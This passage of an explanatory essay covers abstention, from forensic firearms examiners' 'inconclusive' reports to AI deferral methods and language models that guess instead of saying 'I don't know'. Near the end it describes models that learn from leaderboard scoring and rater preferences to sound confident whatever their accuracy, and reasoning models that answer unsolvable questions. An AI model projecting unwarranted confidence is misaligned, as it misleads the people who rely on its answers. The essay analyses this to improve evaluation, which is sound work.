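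In Canada, since *R v Jordan* (2016), a delay of more than 18 months in the lower criminal courts, or 30 months in the higher ones, has counted as unreasonable unless the prosecution can justify it. Delay that the defence caused doesn't count towards these limits. If the prosecution can't justify the delay, the judge must halt the case permanently. This gives the state a strong reason to hurry, but it also means that some guilty people go free without a trial and their victims lose any chance of a verdict.

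There is no such limit on correcting a conviction. In July 2026 the CCRC referred the cases of two men who were still in prison nearly 20 years after their minimum terms had ended. The CCRC's *Crown Court quashes 1970s convictions involving corrupt police officer* describes another case, that of Andrew Sam and Wayne Green, who were 17 and 18 when a court convicted them of attempted theft in January 1972. A corrupt detective, Derek Ridgewell, was central to the case. Because Sam and Green had pleaded guilty in a magistrates' court, they had no ordinary right to appeal their convictions, and only a referral could reopen them. The Crown Court quashed both convictions in 2026, when Sam and Green were about 70.

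## Judging whether an "inconclusive" was justified

Unlike a judge, a forensic examiner has no duty to reach a conclusion. If a firearms examiner cannot tell whether a suspect's pistol fired a cartridge case found at a murder scene, she can report that the comparison is inconclusive. That may be the only honest answer. But she could also report "inconclusive" after seeing enough to rule out the pistol, and nobody reading that word could tell the difference.

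### How examiners compare cartridge cases

A pistol leaves marks on the metal case of each round it fires, for instance where the firing pin strikes. The examiner test-fires the suspect's gun, then compares its cases with the one from the crime scene under a microscope. She starts with features that many guns share, such as the calibre and the shape of the hole for the firing pin. If these differ, she can rule the gun out. If they agree, she compares the microscopic marks that come from the manufacture, use and maintenance of one gun.

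The examiner reports an identification if the individual marks agree well enough, an elimination if they disagree enough, and an inconclusive otherwise. The standard scale divides inconclusives into those with some agreement, those with some disagreement and those with neither, but the examiner decides how much agreement or disagreement is enough.

Researchers test examiners by sending them cartridge cases from known guns. In many early studies, every case had a match somewhere in the package, so examiners could score well by picking the closest one. That wouldn't work in a real investigation, where the police may have the wrong gun. Guyll, Madon and colleagues avoided this problem in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023). They sent 228 examiners at American crime laboratories cases from two models of pistol, the Beretta 92FS and the HiPoint C9. In each comparison, examiners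 received three cases from one gun and a fourth from either the same gun (a match) or another (a mismatch). The table combines the results for both models.

| Examiner's report | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 851 | 5 |
| Inconclusive, some agreement | 38 | 27 |
| Inconclusive, neither | 19 | 86 |
| Inconclusive, some disagreement | 1 | 201 |
| Inconclusive, no reason given | 1 | 9 |
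| Elimination | 1 | 572 |
| Total | 911 | 900 |

The examiners gave only six wrong answers in 1,811 comparisons, but in 382 they gave no answer.

### Three error rates from one study

American federal judges ordinarily consider a technique's error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. For cartridge-case comparison, that rate depends heavily on how one scores those 382 inconclusives.

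| Inconclusives | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 5 of 577 (0.9%) | 1 of 852 (0.1%) |
| Counted as correct | 5 of 900 (0.6%) | 1 of 911 (0.1%) |
| Counted as wrong | 328 of 900 (36.4%) | 60 of 911 (6.6%) |

For different guns, the highest rate is about 65 times the lowest, although the examiners' answers are the same throughout.

Each method can give absurd results. Leaving inconclusives out gives a perfect record on matches to an examiner who identifies one matching case in 100 and abstains on the other 99. Counting them as correct gives a perfect record to someone who never answers. Counting them as wrong penalises an examiner for admitting that a case is too damaged to compare. Anyone scoring a language model that can answer "I don't know" has the same problem. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives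 in Forensic Black Box Studies*, note that American guidance on medical tests effectively treats the "correct" and "wrong" figures as the lower and upper limits of the error rate. Reporting both limits is honest, but a range of 0.6% to 36.4% is of little use to a judge.

Published studies often give the lowest figure. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), an FBI study with 173 volunteers, reported a false-positive rate of 0.9% for cartridge cases. According to Guyll and colleagues, examiners in that study called 51% of the comparisons between different guns inconclusive.

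Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, responded to the criticism that such error rates, in a study of handwriting, treated inconclusives as correct. They replied that an inconclusive counts neither as an error nor as a correct answer. That is a reasonable defence if readers see both rates. In the cartridge-case study, the 0.6% false-positive rate is less impressive given that examiners correctly eliminated only 64% of mismatches.

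### Can an inconclusive be a mistake?

In 2020 Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich, who both study the psychology of forensic judgment, argued that some inconclusives are errors. In their view, an examiner who calls a cartridge case inconclusive is wrong if it has enough clear marks for a firm answer, and right if it has too few. They suggested asking a panel of independent experts which test items were too poor to decide, or inferring this from the answers most examiners gave.

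Their critics replied that an examiner who reports an inconclusive is describing the evidence, which may be insufficient, and makes no claim about the gun that could be false. Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021), in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle*, objected that Dror and Scurich had confused what is true with what an examiner can know. Weller and Morris (2020), in a commentary on Dror and Scurich's paper, were concerned that the proposal treated agreement between examiners as accuracy, when a panel can agree and be wrong. Under the proposal, an examiner could also be marked down for correctly identifying a gun from a cartridge case that the panel thought undecidable.

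*Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* defends "inconclusive" as a category. It uses decision theory to argue that the term can be defined as precisely as "identification" or "exclusion". The deferral band provides such a definition.

An inconclusive can be unjustified even though, as the critics rightly say, nobody can check it against the truth about the gun. Suppose 100 examiners see the same clean cartridge case, and 95 correctly eliminate the gun while five call the comparison inconclusive. The five have said nothing false, but they have failed to report what the evidence showed, which the suspect badly needed the court to hear.

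### What an inconclusive tells the court

An inconclusive can be evidence even though the examiner makes no claim about the gun. *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method* (Cramer, 2023) describes a reanalysis of the cartridge-case data by Andrew Smith and Gary Wells, who had worked on the original study. They found that examiners had called 32% of true mismatches inconclusive but only 1% of true matches, so an inconclusive was about 32 times as likely when the guns were different.

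Cramer presents these as results for all 1,811 comparisons, but they fit only the HiPoint half, in which examiners called 145 of 449 mismatches and 3 of 457 matches inconclusive. The unrounded ratio for HiPoints is nearer 50, though it can't be very precise because only three matches were called inconclusive. For Berettas the ratio is only about 3. For both models together, examiners called 35.9% of mismatches and 6.5% of matches inconclusive, so an inconclusive was about 5.5 times as likely from a mismatch.

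Even the lower ratio should change a juror's mind. Suppose the other evidence makes it an even bet that the suspect's gun fired the shot. To update on an inconclusive, multiply the odds by its rate among matches divided by its rate among mismatches:

1 × (0.065 / 0.359) = 0.18

Odds of 0.18 to 1 are a probability of about 15%. If the other evidence had put the probability at 90% instead of 50%, the inconclusive would lower it to about 62%. A juror who takes "inconclusive" to mean "no information" would stay at 50% or 90%, and the accused would lose the benefit of evidence in his favour.

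The examiners' reasons are even more informative. When they reported some disagreement between the marks, the guns were different in 201 of 202 cases. When they reported some agreement, matches were slightly more common than mismatches. A laboratory that reports only "inconclusive" leaves out this information, like the specialist who writes only "no cancer found".

These ratios shouldn't be applied to every inconclusive, because the cases in the study came straight from test shots. In March 2026, a court filing disclosed that federal examiners could not link a bullet fragment from the autopsy of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist, to the rifle allegedly used to kill him. Some news reports and commentators took this to mean that the bullet didn't match. PolitiFact's *What to know about bullet analysis in Charlie Kirk killing* cites experts who said that inconclusive results are very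 common with rifle bullets, which often break up or deform on impact. If damage fully explains the result, an inconclusive was about as likely whether or not the rifle fired the bullet, so it should hardly change the odds that the rifle did.

For fingerprints, the ratio is reversed. In a large study that Luby and Kadane reanalysed, examiners were 2.2 times as likely to reach no conclusion when the prints came from the same finger as when they came from different fingers. This figure includes prints that examiners rejected as useless before comparing them. So a court needs to know the kind of evidence before it can tell which side an inconclusive favours.

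### Why mismatches end up as inconclusive

Many examiners believe that every gun leaves unique marks and that close agreement between marks is therefore enough to identify one. Disagreement is harder to interpret, since debris, wear, different ammunition or deliberate alteration could make the same gun leave different marks. Some laboratories therefore forbid examiners to eliminate a gun on individual marks alone. The FBI forbids it unless examiners have access to a gun of the same make and model.

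In the cartridge-case study, 18% of examiners never eliminated a gun. They called every mismatch inconclusive and every match an identification, so anyone who knew their habits could have read their "inconclusive" as "different gun". Each examiner judged about four mismatches, so these 41 or so examiners would account for roughly half of the inconclusives on mismatches. Without them, the inconclusive rates would be about 22% for mismatches and 8% for matches, so they explain much of the difference between the two rates, but not all.

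Smith and Wells suggest another reason, which is that most examiners work for the police or prosecutors and may not want to damage their own side's case. That is plausible, but the data can't show whether examiners are acting out of loyalty, out of caution or because of their laboratory's rules. Smith and Wells propose asking examiners whether the marks match and, separately, whether damage or alteration could explain a difference. An examiner who worries about alteration could still tell the court that the marks don't match.

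### Following the method

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, offer a way to judge an inconclusive without calling it correct or incorrect. They ask separately whether the examiner followed the method and how well the method tells matches from mismatches. They work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but the paper gives their own views.

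Suppose a laboratory's method requires at least eight matching features for an identification and has no other criteria. An examiner who finds six acts appropriately if she reports "inconclusive" and inappropriately if she reports an identification, even a correct one. If she finds ten, "inconclusive" is inappropriate, and an identification is appropriate even if it later proves wrong.

To assess the method itself, Swofford and colleagues want laboratories to publish how often it gives each of the three answers for matches and for mismatches. They compare two imaginary methods that each give a wrong answer for 1% of matches and 1% of mismatches. The first gives an inconclusive for 10% of matches and 40% of mismatches, and the second does the reverse. Although the error rates are the same, an inconclusive from the first method multiplies the odds of a mismatch by four, while one from the second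 divides them by four.

Both questions matter because a laboratory can follow a bad rule perfectly. If it forbids eliminations, an examiner who reports a clear mismatch as inconclusive has made an "appropriate" decision, and only the table of results will show how often this happens. A laboratory without detailed written criteria also has nothing to check its examiners' decisions against.

Reed reports in *Texas Forensic Science Commission Supports NIST Recommendations* that the commission has set up a working group to put NIST's recommendations into practice. One practitioner told the commission's lawyer that this would be difficult at first.

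### Blaming the examiner or the item

Luby and Kadane instead look for patterns across a whole study. They imagine one in which eight examiners each judge the same four items and a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. If two examiners call every item inconclusive and the other six always decide, the inconclusives are due to those two examiners. If all eight decide on three items and call the fourth inconclusive, the inconclusives are due to that item.

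Real studies fall somewhere in between. Luby and Kadane calculate how much the inconclusive rate varies between examiners and how much it varies between items. The examiners' share of the blame is:

variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between items)

They count that share of the inconclusives as failures and attribute the rest to the items. They also fit a statistical model that accounts for examiners in these studies seeing different sets of items.

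Under the model, 20% of inconclusives on fingerprints from different fingers are attributable to the examiners, which raises the failure rate from the reported 0.1% to about 4%. For bullets from different guns in the FBI study, the share is 87%, even after excluding examiners who never eliminated a gun on individual marks, and the failure rate rises from 0.8% to 51%.

When firearms examiners failed to reach the right answer on bullets, they usually gave no answer, so the result doesn't mean that they are wrong half the time. Their share of the blame also depends on how much the test items vary in difficulty. If the items are all about equally difficult, most of the blame falls on the examiners.

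The formula can also miss a fault that all the examiners share. If they all refuse to eliminate any gun, they don't differ from one another, so the formula attributes none of their inconclusives to them. Something similar happened with the examiners who made no eliminations on individual marks. The simple calculation attributed 25% of their inconclusives on mismatches to them, but the fuller model attributed more than 99%.

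### Do examiners behave differently in a test?

Most of these figures come from volunteers who knew they were being tested, which is one of several reasons to doubt that the figures apply to ordinary casework. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) argues that design flaws invalidate all the firearms studies it reviewed and that the true error rates are unknown.

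Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has slipped mock cases into its examiners' normal work. *Blind testing in firearms*, a report of early results, gives an inconclusive rate of 74% when the right answer was elimination and 31% when it was identification. So the imbalance also appears when examiners think the case is real.

Examiners sometimes realise that a mock case isn't real. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (March 2026) describes one who noticed that a supposedly recent gun smelled too old. The laboratory's head, Peter Stout, offered a gift card to anyone who spotted a mock case and charged a dollar for a wrong guess. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), by Scurich, Stout and others, compares the mock cases that examiners spotted with those they didn't. (The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour when they know they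 are being studied.) Examiners were 43.5% more likely to call a case inconclusive when they recognised it as a test.

If this is typical, the published error rates are too low. An examiner who avoids the hardest comparisons in a test but decides them at work will make mistakes that the test never recorded. Dror told the journal that the Houston results refuted all the firearms studies "as they have been conducted to date".

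Others disagree. Guyll told Undark that several problems prevented firm conclusions, but wouldn't discuss them on the record. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said the paper had quoted his testimony without important context, and that comparing one laboratory's tests with national studies was "comparing apples to oranges". The journal's editor said he had opened an investigation after people raised concerns. Scurich thought the criticisms had little substance, but didn't answer Undark's question about the investigation. The journal does not seem to have announced an outcome.

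Stout is cautious about the results because the programme was built for quality control and only a few examiners took part. Only three of 11 recognised the mock samples. The mock cases they spotted may also have been harder or easier to compare than the convincing ones.

Scurich and his colleagues also draw a weak comparison between inconclusive rates in some studies, which exceeded 50%, and the rate in casework, which examiners surveyed in 2022 put at about 20%. The examiners in Guyll and colleagues' study knew it was a study, and their overall rate was 21%, while the Houston examiners who didn't recognise the tests had a rate of 40%. Much of the difference may come from how hard the items are and how many of them are mismatches.

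### Auditing abstentions

Auditors of abstentions should start with cases whose true answers are known, ideally mixed into normal work without the examiners' knowledge, and count how often examiners give each answer for true matches and for true mismatches. If abstentions are equally common in both groups, an abstention doesn't favor either answer. If they aren't, people who rely on the reports should know which answer an abstention makes more likely. Without such cases, an auditor can find out whether examiners agree, but not whether they are all holding back the same evidence.

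The auditor should then compare examiners on the same items, or at least similar ones. At the 36% rate in the cartridge-case study, an examiner would call four mismatches in a row inconclusive by chance about 1.7% of the time. That would be about four of the 228 examiners, but about 41 never eliminated a gun. A gap this large points to a personal habit or a laboratory rule, and the auditor can ask which it is. Comparing colleagues who trained together may not be enough, because Hofmann, Vanderplas and Carriquiry (2021), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, found stark differences between regions with different norms for training and reporting.

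Justified abstentions should also become more common as items get harder. Berettas generally leave fewer useful marks than HiPoints, and as expected, the inconclusive rate for matches was 12% for Berettas and under 1% for HiPoints. For mismatches, it was 39% for Berettas and 32% for HiPoints, a difference small enough to be chance. Difficulty is therefore a much weaker explanation for inconclusives on mismatches, which are the ones most likely to hurt an innocent suspect. For this check to work, someone other than the examiners under audit should rate the difficulty of the items before seeing the examiners' answers. Otherwise an examiner could make an easy item look hard by abstaining on it.

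Auditing individual examiners also requires many more cases per examiner than most studies provide. Each examiner in the cartridge-case study made only eight comparisons, enough to reveal a pattern across the group but too few to judge most individuals. Each examiner in the fingerprint study saw about 100 items, and Luby and Kadane think this is why their simple and model-based estimates agreed so closely.

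## Building a model that hands cases over

Engineers who build an AI system write its rule for abstaining themselves, whereas a laboratory often has to infer its examiners' rule from their past reports. Suppose a hospital wants software that reads chest X-rays, reports on the easy ones and passes the rest to a radiologist. The hospital first needs a confidence score for each reading and evidence that the scores are accurate. It must then choose the score below which the radiologist takes over, and test the system on X-rays unlike those the model learned from.

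### From a score to a probability

A typical image classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer, then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, like probabilities. If "suspicious" gets 0.95 and "clear" gets 0.05, the software can report 95% confidence. But the confidence figures from neural networks are often far too high, as Doku notes in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026).

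Engineers can get a score in other ways. They can train several copies of a model and measure how often the copies disagree. With a language model, they can ask it to state its confidence in words, or repeat the question and see whether the answer changes. On a multiple-choice question, they can read off the probability of each option if the company that runs the model releases those probabilities. OpenAI doesn't release them for its reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), so Machcha, Yerra and colleagues had to leave those models out of a medical test in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026).

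To find out how far to trust the scores, the hospital needs X-rays with known outcomes that weren't used in training, because a model usually does better on cases it has learned from. Suppose the software scores 500 of these X-rays at about 95% confidence and gets 430 right. The hospital should then treat a score of 95% as an 86% chance of being right. The margin of error on that figure is about three percentage points with 500 cases, but would be about 15 points with 20. The hospital therefore needs plenty of cases with scores near any cut-off it is considering.

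Another method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a single number, which engineers choose so that the model's confidence fits the fresh cases as well as possible. If there are two possible answers and the number is 2, the odds shrink to their square root. A confidence of 99% (odds of 99 to 1) falls to 91% (about 10 to 1), and 90% (9 to 1) falls to 75% (3 to 1). This method needs less data because engineers estimate only one number, but it can't correct a model that is overconfident about some kinds of X-ray and underconfident about others.

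Temperature scaling also doesn't make the model's confidence scores better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. When there are two possible answers, it keeps the X-rays in the same order of confidence, so a hospital that sends the 100 with the lowest confidence to a radiologist would send the same 100 as before. Calibration matters when the hospital wants to compare the model's chance of being right with the radiologist's.

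### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the model's confidence as it is and produces a set of plausible answers instead. A set with several answers in it means that the model is uncertain. For a multiple-choice medical exam, the steps are:

1. Set aside some questions with known answers that the model hasn't learned from. Machcha and colleagues used 30% of their questions.
2. For each of these, take the probability the model gave to the right answer and subtract it from 1. A high result means the model gave the right answer little weight.
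3. Put the results in order and find the value that 90% of them don't exceed, with a small allowance for the size of the sample. With 99 questions, this is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new question, keep every option that would score 0.70 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 30%.
5. If exactly one option is left, give it as the answer. Otherwise, pass the question to a person.

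If the model gives the four options 80%, 12%, 5% and 3%, only the first is left, so the system answers. If it gives them 45%, 35%, 15% and 5%, two are left, so a person decides.

The method is attractive because it mathematically guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of the sets will contain the right answer. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, as long as the new questions come from the same source as those set aside. A poor model meets it by producing large sets, so it hands over many questions.

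The guarantee applies to all the sets together, so the system can be right less often on the questions it answers alone. Suppose it narrows 600 of 1,000 questions to one option and leaves several options for the other 400. The right answer might be in 395 of the larger sets and only 505 of the single-option ones. That makes 900 in total, which meets the 90% guarantee, but the system is right on only 84% of the questions it answers. Researchers call the 90% figure "coverage", but the same word more often means the share of cases a system decides itself, which is 60% here.

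### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose the hospital's software reads 1,000 X-rays. It is right on 99% of the 700 easiest, 90% of the next 200 and 60% of the hardest 100, so on its own it makes 7 + 20 + 40 = 67 errors. The radiologist is right 85% of the time on each group. The table shows what happens as the hospital passes more cases to her.

| Cases deferred | Model's errors | Radiologist's errors | Total errors | Model's error rate on the cases it keeps |
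|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 0 | 67 | 6.7% |
| Hardest 100 | 27 | 15 | 42 | 3.0% |
| Hardest 300 | 7 | 45 | 52 | 1.0% |
| All 1,000 | 0 | 150 | 150 | – |

Deferring the hardest 100 cases to the radiologist prevents 25 errors. Deferring another 200 adds ten errors, because the model is right on 90% of those cases and the radiologist on only 85%. Yet the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps, shown in the last column, continues to rise. The vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy on the cases its software handles, even though the hospital would be better off with a version that is 97% accurate on the cases it handles.

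The best cut-off therefore depends on how accurate the person taking over is, so two hospitals using the same software could be right to choose different cut-offs. If the radiologist were right 95% of the time, deferring 100 cases would leave 32 errors and deferring 300 would leave 22.

If all errors are equally bad, the model should defer when its chance of being wrong exceeds the reviewer's by more than the burden of a review, measured in errors. Suppose 50 reviews are as burdensome as one error, so each review counts as 0.02 errors. With the original radiologist, whose chance of error is 0.15, the model should defer when its own chance of error is above 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17, and answer when it is more than 83% sure. This 0.17 is the t in Chow's rule. When a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, the hospital needs two thresholds instead, one at each edge of a deferral band.

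The radiologist may not have time for every case that qualifies. If she can read only 60 of the hardest 100, there will be 52 errors in total, the same as if she read 300 cases. The hospital also has to choose between a fixed cut-off and a fixed quota for days when many images are poor. With a cut-off of 83%, she could receive 150 cases on such a day. A quota of 60 keeps her workload steady, but the software will report on images it would have passed to her the day before. Patients whose X-rays arrive that day then run a higher risk of error, and they might not be told.

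### When the cases change

All this assumes that next year's X-rays resemble the ones the hospital used to set the cut-off. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the model may misread the new images with high confidence.

Doku shows that raising the confidence cut-off never lowers the accuracy of the remaining answers as long as the model is no more accurate within any band of confidence than on the cases above it. Suppose the model is right on 97% of X-rays when its confidence is between 90% and 95%, but on only 92% when its confidence is higher. Moving the cut-off from 90% to 95% then discards the better readings and keeps the worse ones. The mathematics is simple, as Doku says, and the more useful part of the paper is about when such reversals happen.

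It distinguishes between having too little data and having data that no longer applies. A film website has little information about a new film with five ratings, so the number of ratings is a reasonable measure of confidence. But if tastes have changed, a film with thousands of old ratings looks safe to predict when it isn't. On film ratings split by date, raising a cut-off based on the number of ratings lowered accuracy at three points, no better than abstaining at random. Measuring disagreement between several models, or accounting for how recent the ratings were, reduced the number of these drops to one or two. When the problem was too little data, higher cut-offs almost always improved accuracy, including on a set of hospital records.

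Doku also tested the common approach of training a second model to spot exceptional cases. On the training data, that model ranked a random exceptional case above a random ordinary one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On later or otherwise different data, the figure fell to about 62%.

This is a preprint by one author, and most of the data come from films and shopping, but the check it recommends is easy to run. The hospital can hold back the most recent year of X-rays, or get some from another hospital, and plot accuracy against confidence. If the most confident readings are not the most accurate, no choice of cut-off will fix the problem, and the hospital needs a different confidence score.

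### Learning to defer

So far the radiologist has been equally accurate on every kind of case, which is unrealistic. Suppose 20 of the hardest 100 X-rays are so blurred that she is right on only 10 of them, while she is right on 75 of the other 80. Her average is still 85%. The model is right on 60% of each kind, so it should keep the blurred ones, even though it is very unsure about them. Deferring only the other 80 leaves 40 errors in total instead of 42 and saves her 20 reviews.

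Suppose that 50 of the 200 middling X-rays show a condition the radiologist knows well. She would be right on 49 of them and the model on 45. The model's confidence in these cases is 90%, but deferring them prevents another four errors. The hospital now makes 36 errors and defers 130 cases. No cut-off on the model's confidence could select those 130, because the best cases to defer are those where the radiologist does better than the model.

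Learning to defer means training a model to make this comparison. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave the method its usual form. The model trains on cases that have both the true answer and the expert's answer. Ideally, training would directly minimise the number of errors the model and expert make together, counting the model's errors when it answers and the expert's when it defers. That doesn't work in practice because training changes the model in tiny steps, and a tiny step usually leaves the number of errors unchanged.

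Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smoother substitute. They give the model one extra output, "defer", alongside the ordinary answers, and all the outputs add up to 1. The loss for each training case is:

−log(output for the true answer) − e × log(output for "defer")

Here e is 1 if the expert was right about the case and 0 if not. The first term is the standard loss for training a classifier. The second rewards deferring, but only on cases where the expert was right.

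Suppose the true answer is "suspicious" and the outputs are 0.5 for "suspicious", 0.2 for "clear" and 0.3 for "defer". If the radiologist was right, the loss is 0.693 + 1.204 = 1.897, and training can reduce it by raising either "suspicious" or "defer". If she was wrong, the loss is 0.693, and raising "defer" can only take weight away from the true answer.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, each ordinary output settles at the probability of that answer divided by 1 + r, where r is the probability that the expert is right. The "defer" output settles at r / (1 + r). If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right and the radiologist has an 85% chance, the two outputs are 0.32 and 0.46, so the model defers. If its best answer has a 90% chance, they are 0.49 and 0.46, so it answers. Researchers call the loss "consistent" because minimising it leads to the right decisions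 under these conditions, but consistency doesn't establish how much data is enough.

The correct answers must come from somewhere other than the expert. If the hospital treated the radiologist's own reports as correct, she would appear to be right every time, and the model would learn to defer every case to her. For chest X-rays, researchers could instead follow patients for a year to see who develops cancer, as the Leeds study did. The model also learns a particular radiologist's strengths as they were when she read the training cases, and she may later tire or leave.

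### Several experts, few labels

When a hospital has several radiologists, the obvious extension is to give the model a "defer" output for each and add a term to the loss for each one who got the case right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that if six of eight experts get a case right, it has seven times its normal weight in training. Cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on cases where the choice of who decides hardly matters.

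One fix rewards only a single correct expert per case, the one the model already favours. But the model's outputs must add up to 1, so training lowers the outputs for the other experts who were right. An expert whose output starts slightly lower can fall further and further behind, which is particularly bad for a specialist who is valuable only on rare cases.

Montreuil and colleagues propose separating the two questions. One part of the model estimates the probability of each answer, and a separate output for each expert estimates the chance that the expert is right. The model defers when the highest estimate for an expert exceeds the probability of its own best answer. In their comparison, theirs was the only method that both stayed stable as they added experts and improved on the classifier alone on every real dataset. Those datasets covered small photographs and forest types, so the method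 still needs to be tested with doctors.

Hospitals often buy a finished model and can't retrain it. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) cover this situation as well as the one where the model and the deferral rule are trained together. For a fixed model, their two-stage method treats the model as one more expert and trains only the rule for assigning cases. They prove that, under certain assumptions, minimising their loss will find a perfect assignment rule if one exists among the rules on offer. Because real experts make mistakes that no assignment can avoid, Mao, Mohri and Zhong also give guarantees for situations where no perfect rule is available.

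Expert labels are a bigger obstacle. To train on 10,000 X-rays with five radiologists, the standard method needs 50,000 readings, which may be more work than the software will ever save. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) ask at most one expert about each case. Their algorithm keeps a pool of deferral rules that still look plausible. For each case it picks an expert at random, and is more likely to request that expert's answer when the rules disagree about that expert. It gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to request, which keeps the results from being biased. If it had a one-in-five chance of picking a radiologist and a one-in-two chance of then asking her, her answer counts ten times. In their experiments, the algorithm matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the expert queries, and it saved more when there were more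 experts.

In another approach, described in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues estimate the missing expert answers from the available ones and build workload limits into the training. Without such limits, a model trained only for accuracy sends every hard case to the best radiologist. Suppose one radiologist is right 95% of the time and another 90%, and there are 100 cases on which the model is right 60% of the time. Sending them all to the first radiologist leaves 5 errors. Splitting them equally leaves 7 or 8, still far below the model's 40, and gives each radiologist only 50 to read. The paper itself proposes using conformal prediction to choose between experts without training a deferral model, which would suit a department whose staff change often.

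The information an expert sees can matter as much as who the expert is. Suppose Dr Shah is wrong on 15% of cases when she sees only the new X-ray and 5% when she also has the patient's old scans, while Dr Evans is wrong on 12% without the old scans and 11% with them. If finding the old scans carries a penalty equal to 2 percentage points of error, the best choice is Dr Shah with the scans, at a total of 7%. A system that first chose the better doctor without scans would have picked Dr Evans. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a model to choose the expert and the information together. They also prove that an obvious shortcut, multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information, can pick the wrong expert, because a source with a high penalty can count against an expert even when nobody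 would use it.

An expert who is wrong in a predictable way can also be useful. If a radiologist measures every nodule 3 mm too large, subtracting 3 mm corrects her measurements. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) train a system to correct experts' numerical answers while it learns whom to ask. An expert looks worse than she is until the system has learned the correction, and if the system stops asking her too early, it will never learn it. Their method therefore allows for its own early errors before it stops asking an expert. It had lower total costs on four test datasets than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged, so the comparison mostly shows that correcting answers helps. The method works only if someone eventually finds out the true measurement.

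### Why language models guess

Learning to defer suits a system with a fixed list of answers and a known reviewer. A language model such as ChatGPT can produce almost any answer to almost any question, and there is often no reviewer to take over. It should at least say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests discourage models from admitting ignorance. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.1 points on average. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and each can answer 60 correctly without guessing. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets 10 right and 30 wrong, and ranks higher with a score of 70.

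Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with "I don't know" still worth zero. (This t is not the one in Chow's rule.) If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The average score from answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. Answering when 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and answering when 70% sure loses 0.2. The first of the two models would still score 60, but the second would score 70 − 90 = −20.

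Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, want the change made to the existing tests that dominate leaderboards. They think extra tests for false answers would help less, since a developer's model could do well on one of them and still gain by guessing on all the other tests.

The right target depends on what happens after the model abstains. In the X-ray example, where the radiologist is right 85% of the time, the target would be 85% if her time were free, and the model would lose 5.7 points for a wrong answer. If nobody takes over and a mistake does little harm, a much lower target makes sense. A test with a single target suits only some uses. The new scoring gives developers a reason to build models that abstain well, but it doesn't provide a method for building them.

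Tests may not be the only cause. Companies also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained on those ratings can learn to sound sure no matter how likely it is to be right, and changing the leaderboards wouldn't remove that incentive.

### Do they abstain when they should?

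*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that included questions without a good answer. Some had no known answer, some left out necessary details, and others rested on a false premise or outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training covers.

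That last result fits the argument about incentives, because reasoning training commonly rewards correct answers to solvable problems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but the models often fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, engineers may be able to use that internal signal to make a model abstain. The paper also proposes a method to improve abstention. The models in both studies are now more than a year old, so neither study shows how often current models abstain.

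Machcha and colleagues took about 2,000 medical exam questions and made versions with the most important clue missing, with an added option to abstain, and with both changes. Adding the option increased the models' uncertainty much more than removing the clue did. Part of this increase may be mechanical, since a conformal prediction set can include more answers when there is an extra option. Using larger models, worked examples or instructions to reason step by step made little difference to abstention.

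The researchers also had people check 50 of the questions for one family of models, Qwen. For 49 of them, the reviewers judged whether a clinician should abstain with the clue missing, and said yes for 38. The models abstained in only five of those 38, a sensitivity of 13% in the terms of the first section, and in two of the other 11.

The instructions may have contributed to this result. They stated that one option was correct and asked the models to make their "best effort" to select it, which sounds like an invitation to guess. The models also couldn't ask for the missing information, as a clinician would in a real consultation. The models in the study, which included GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, all date from 2025 or earlier.

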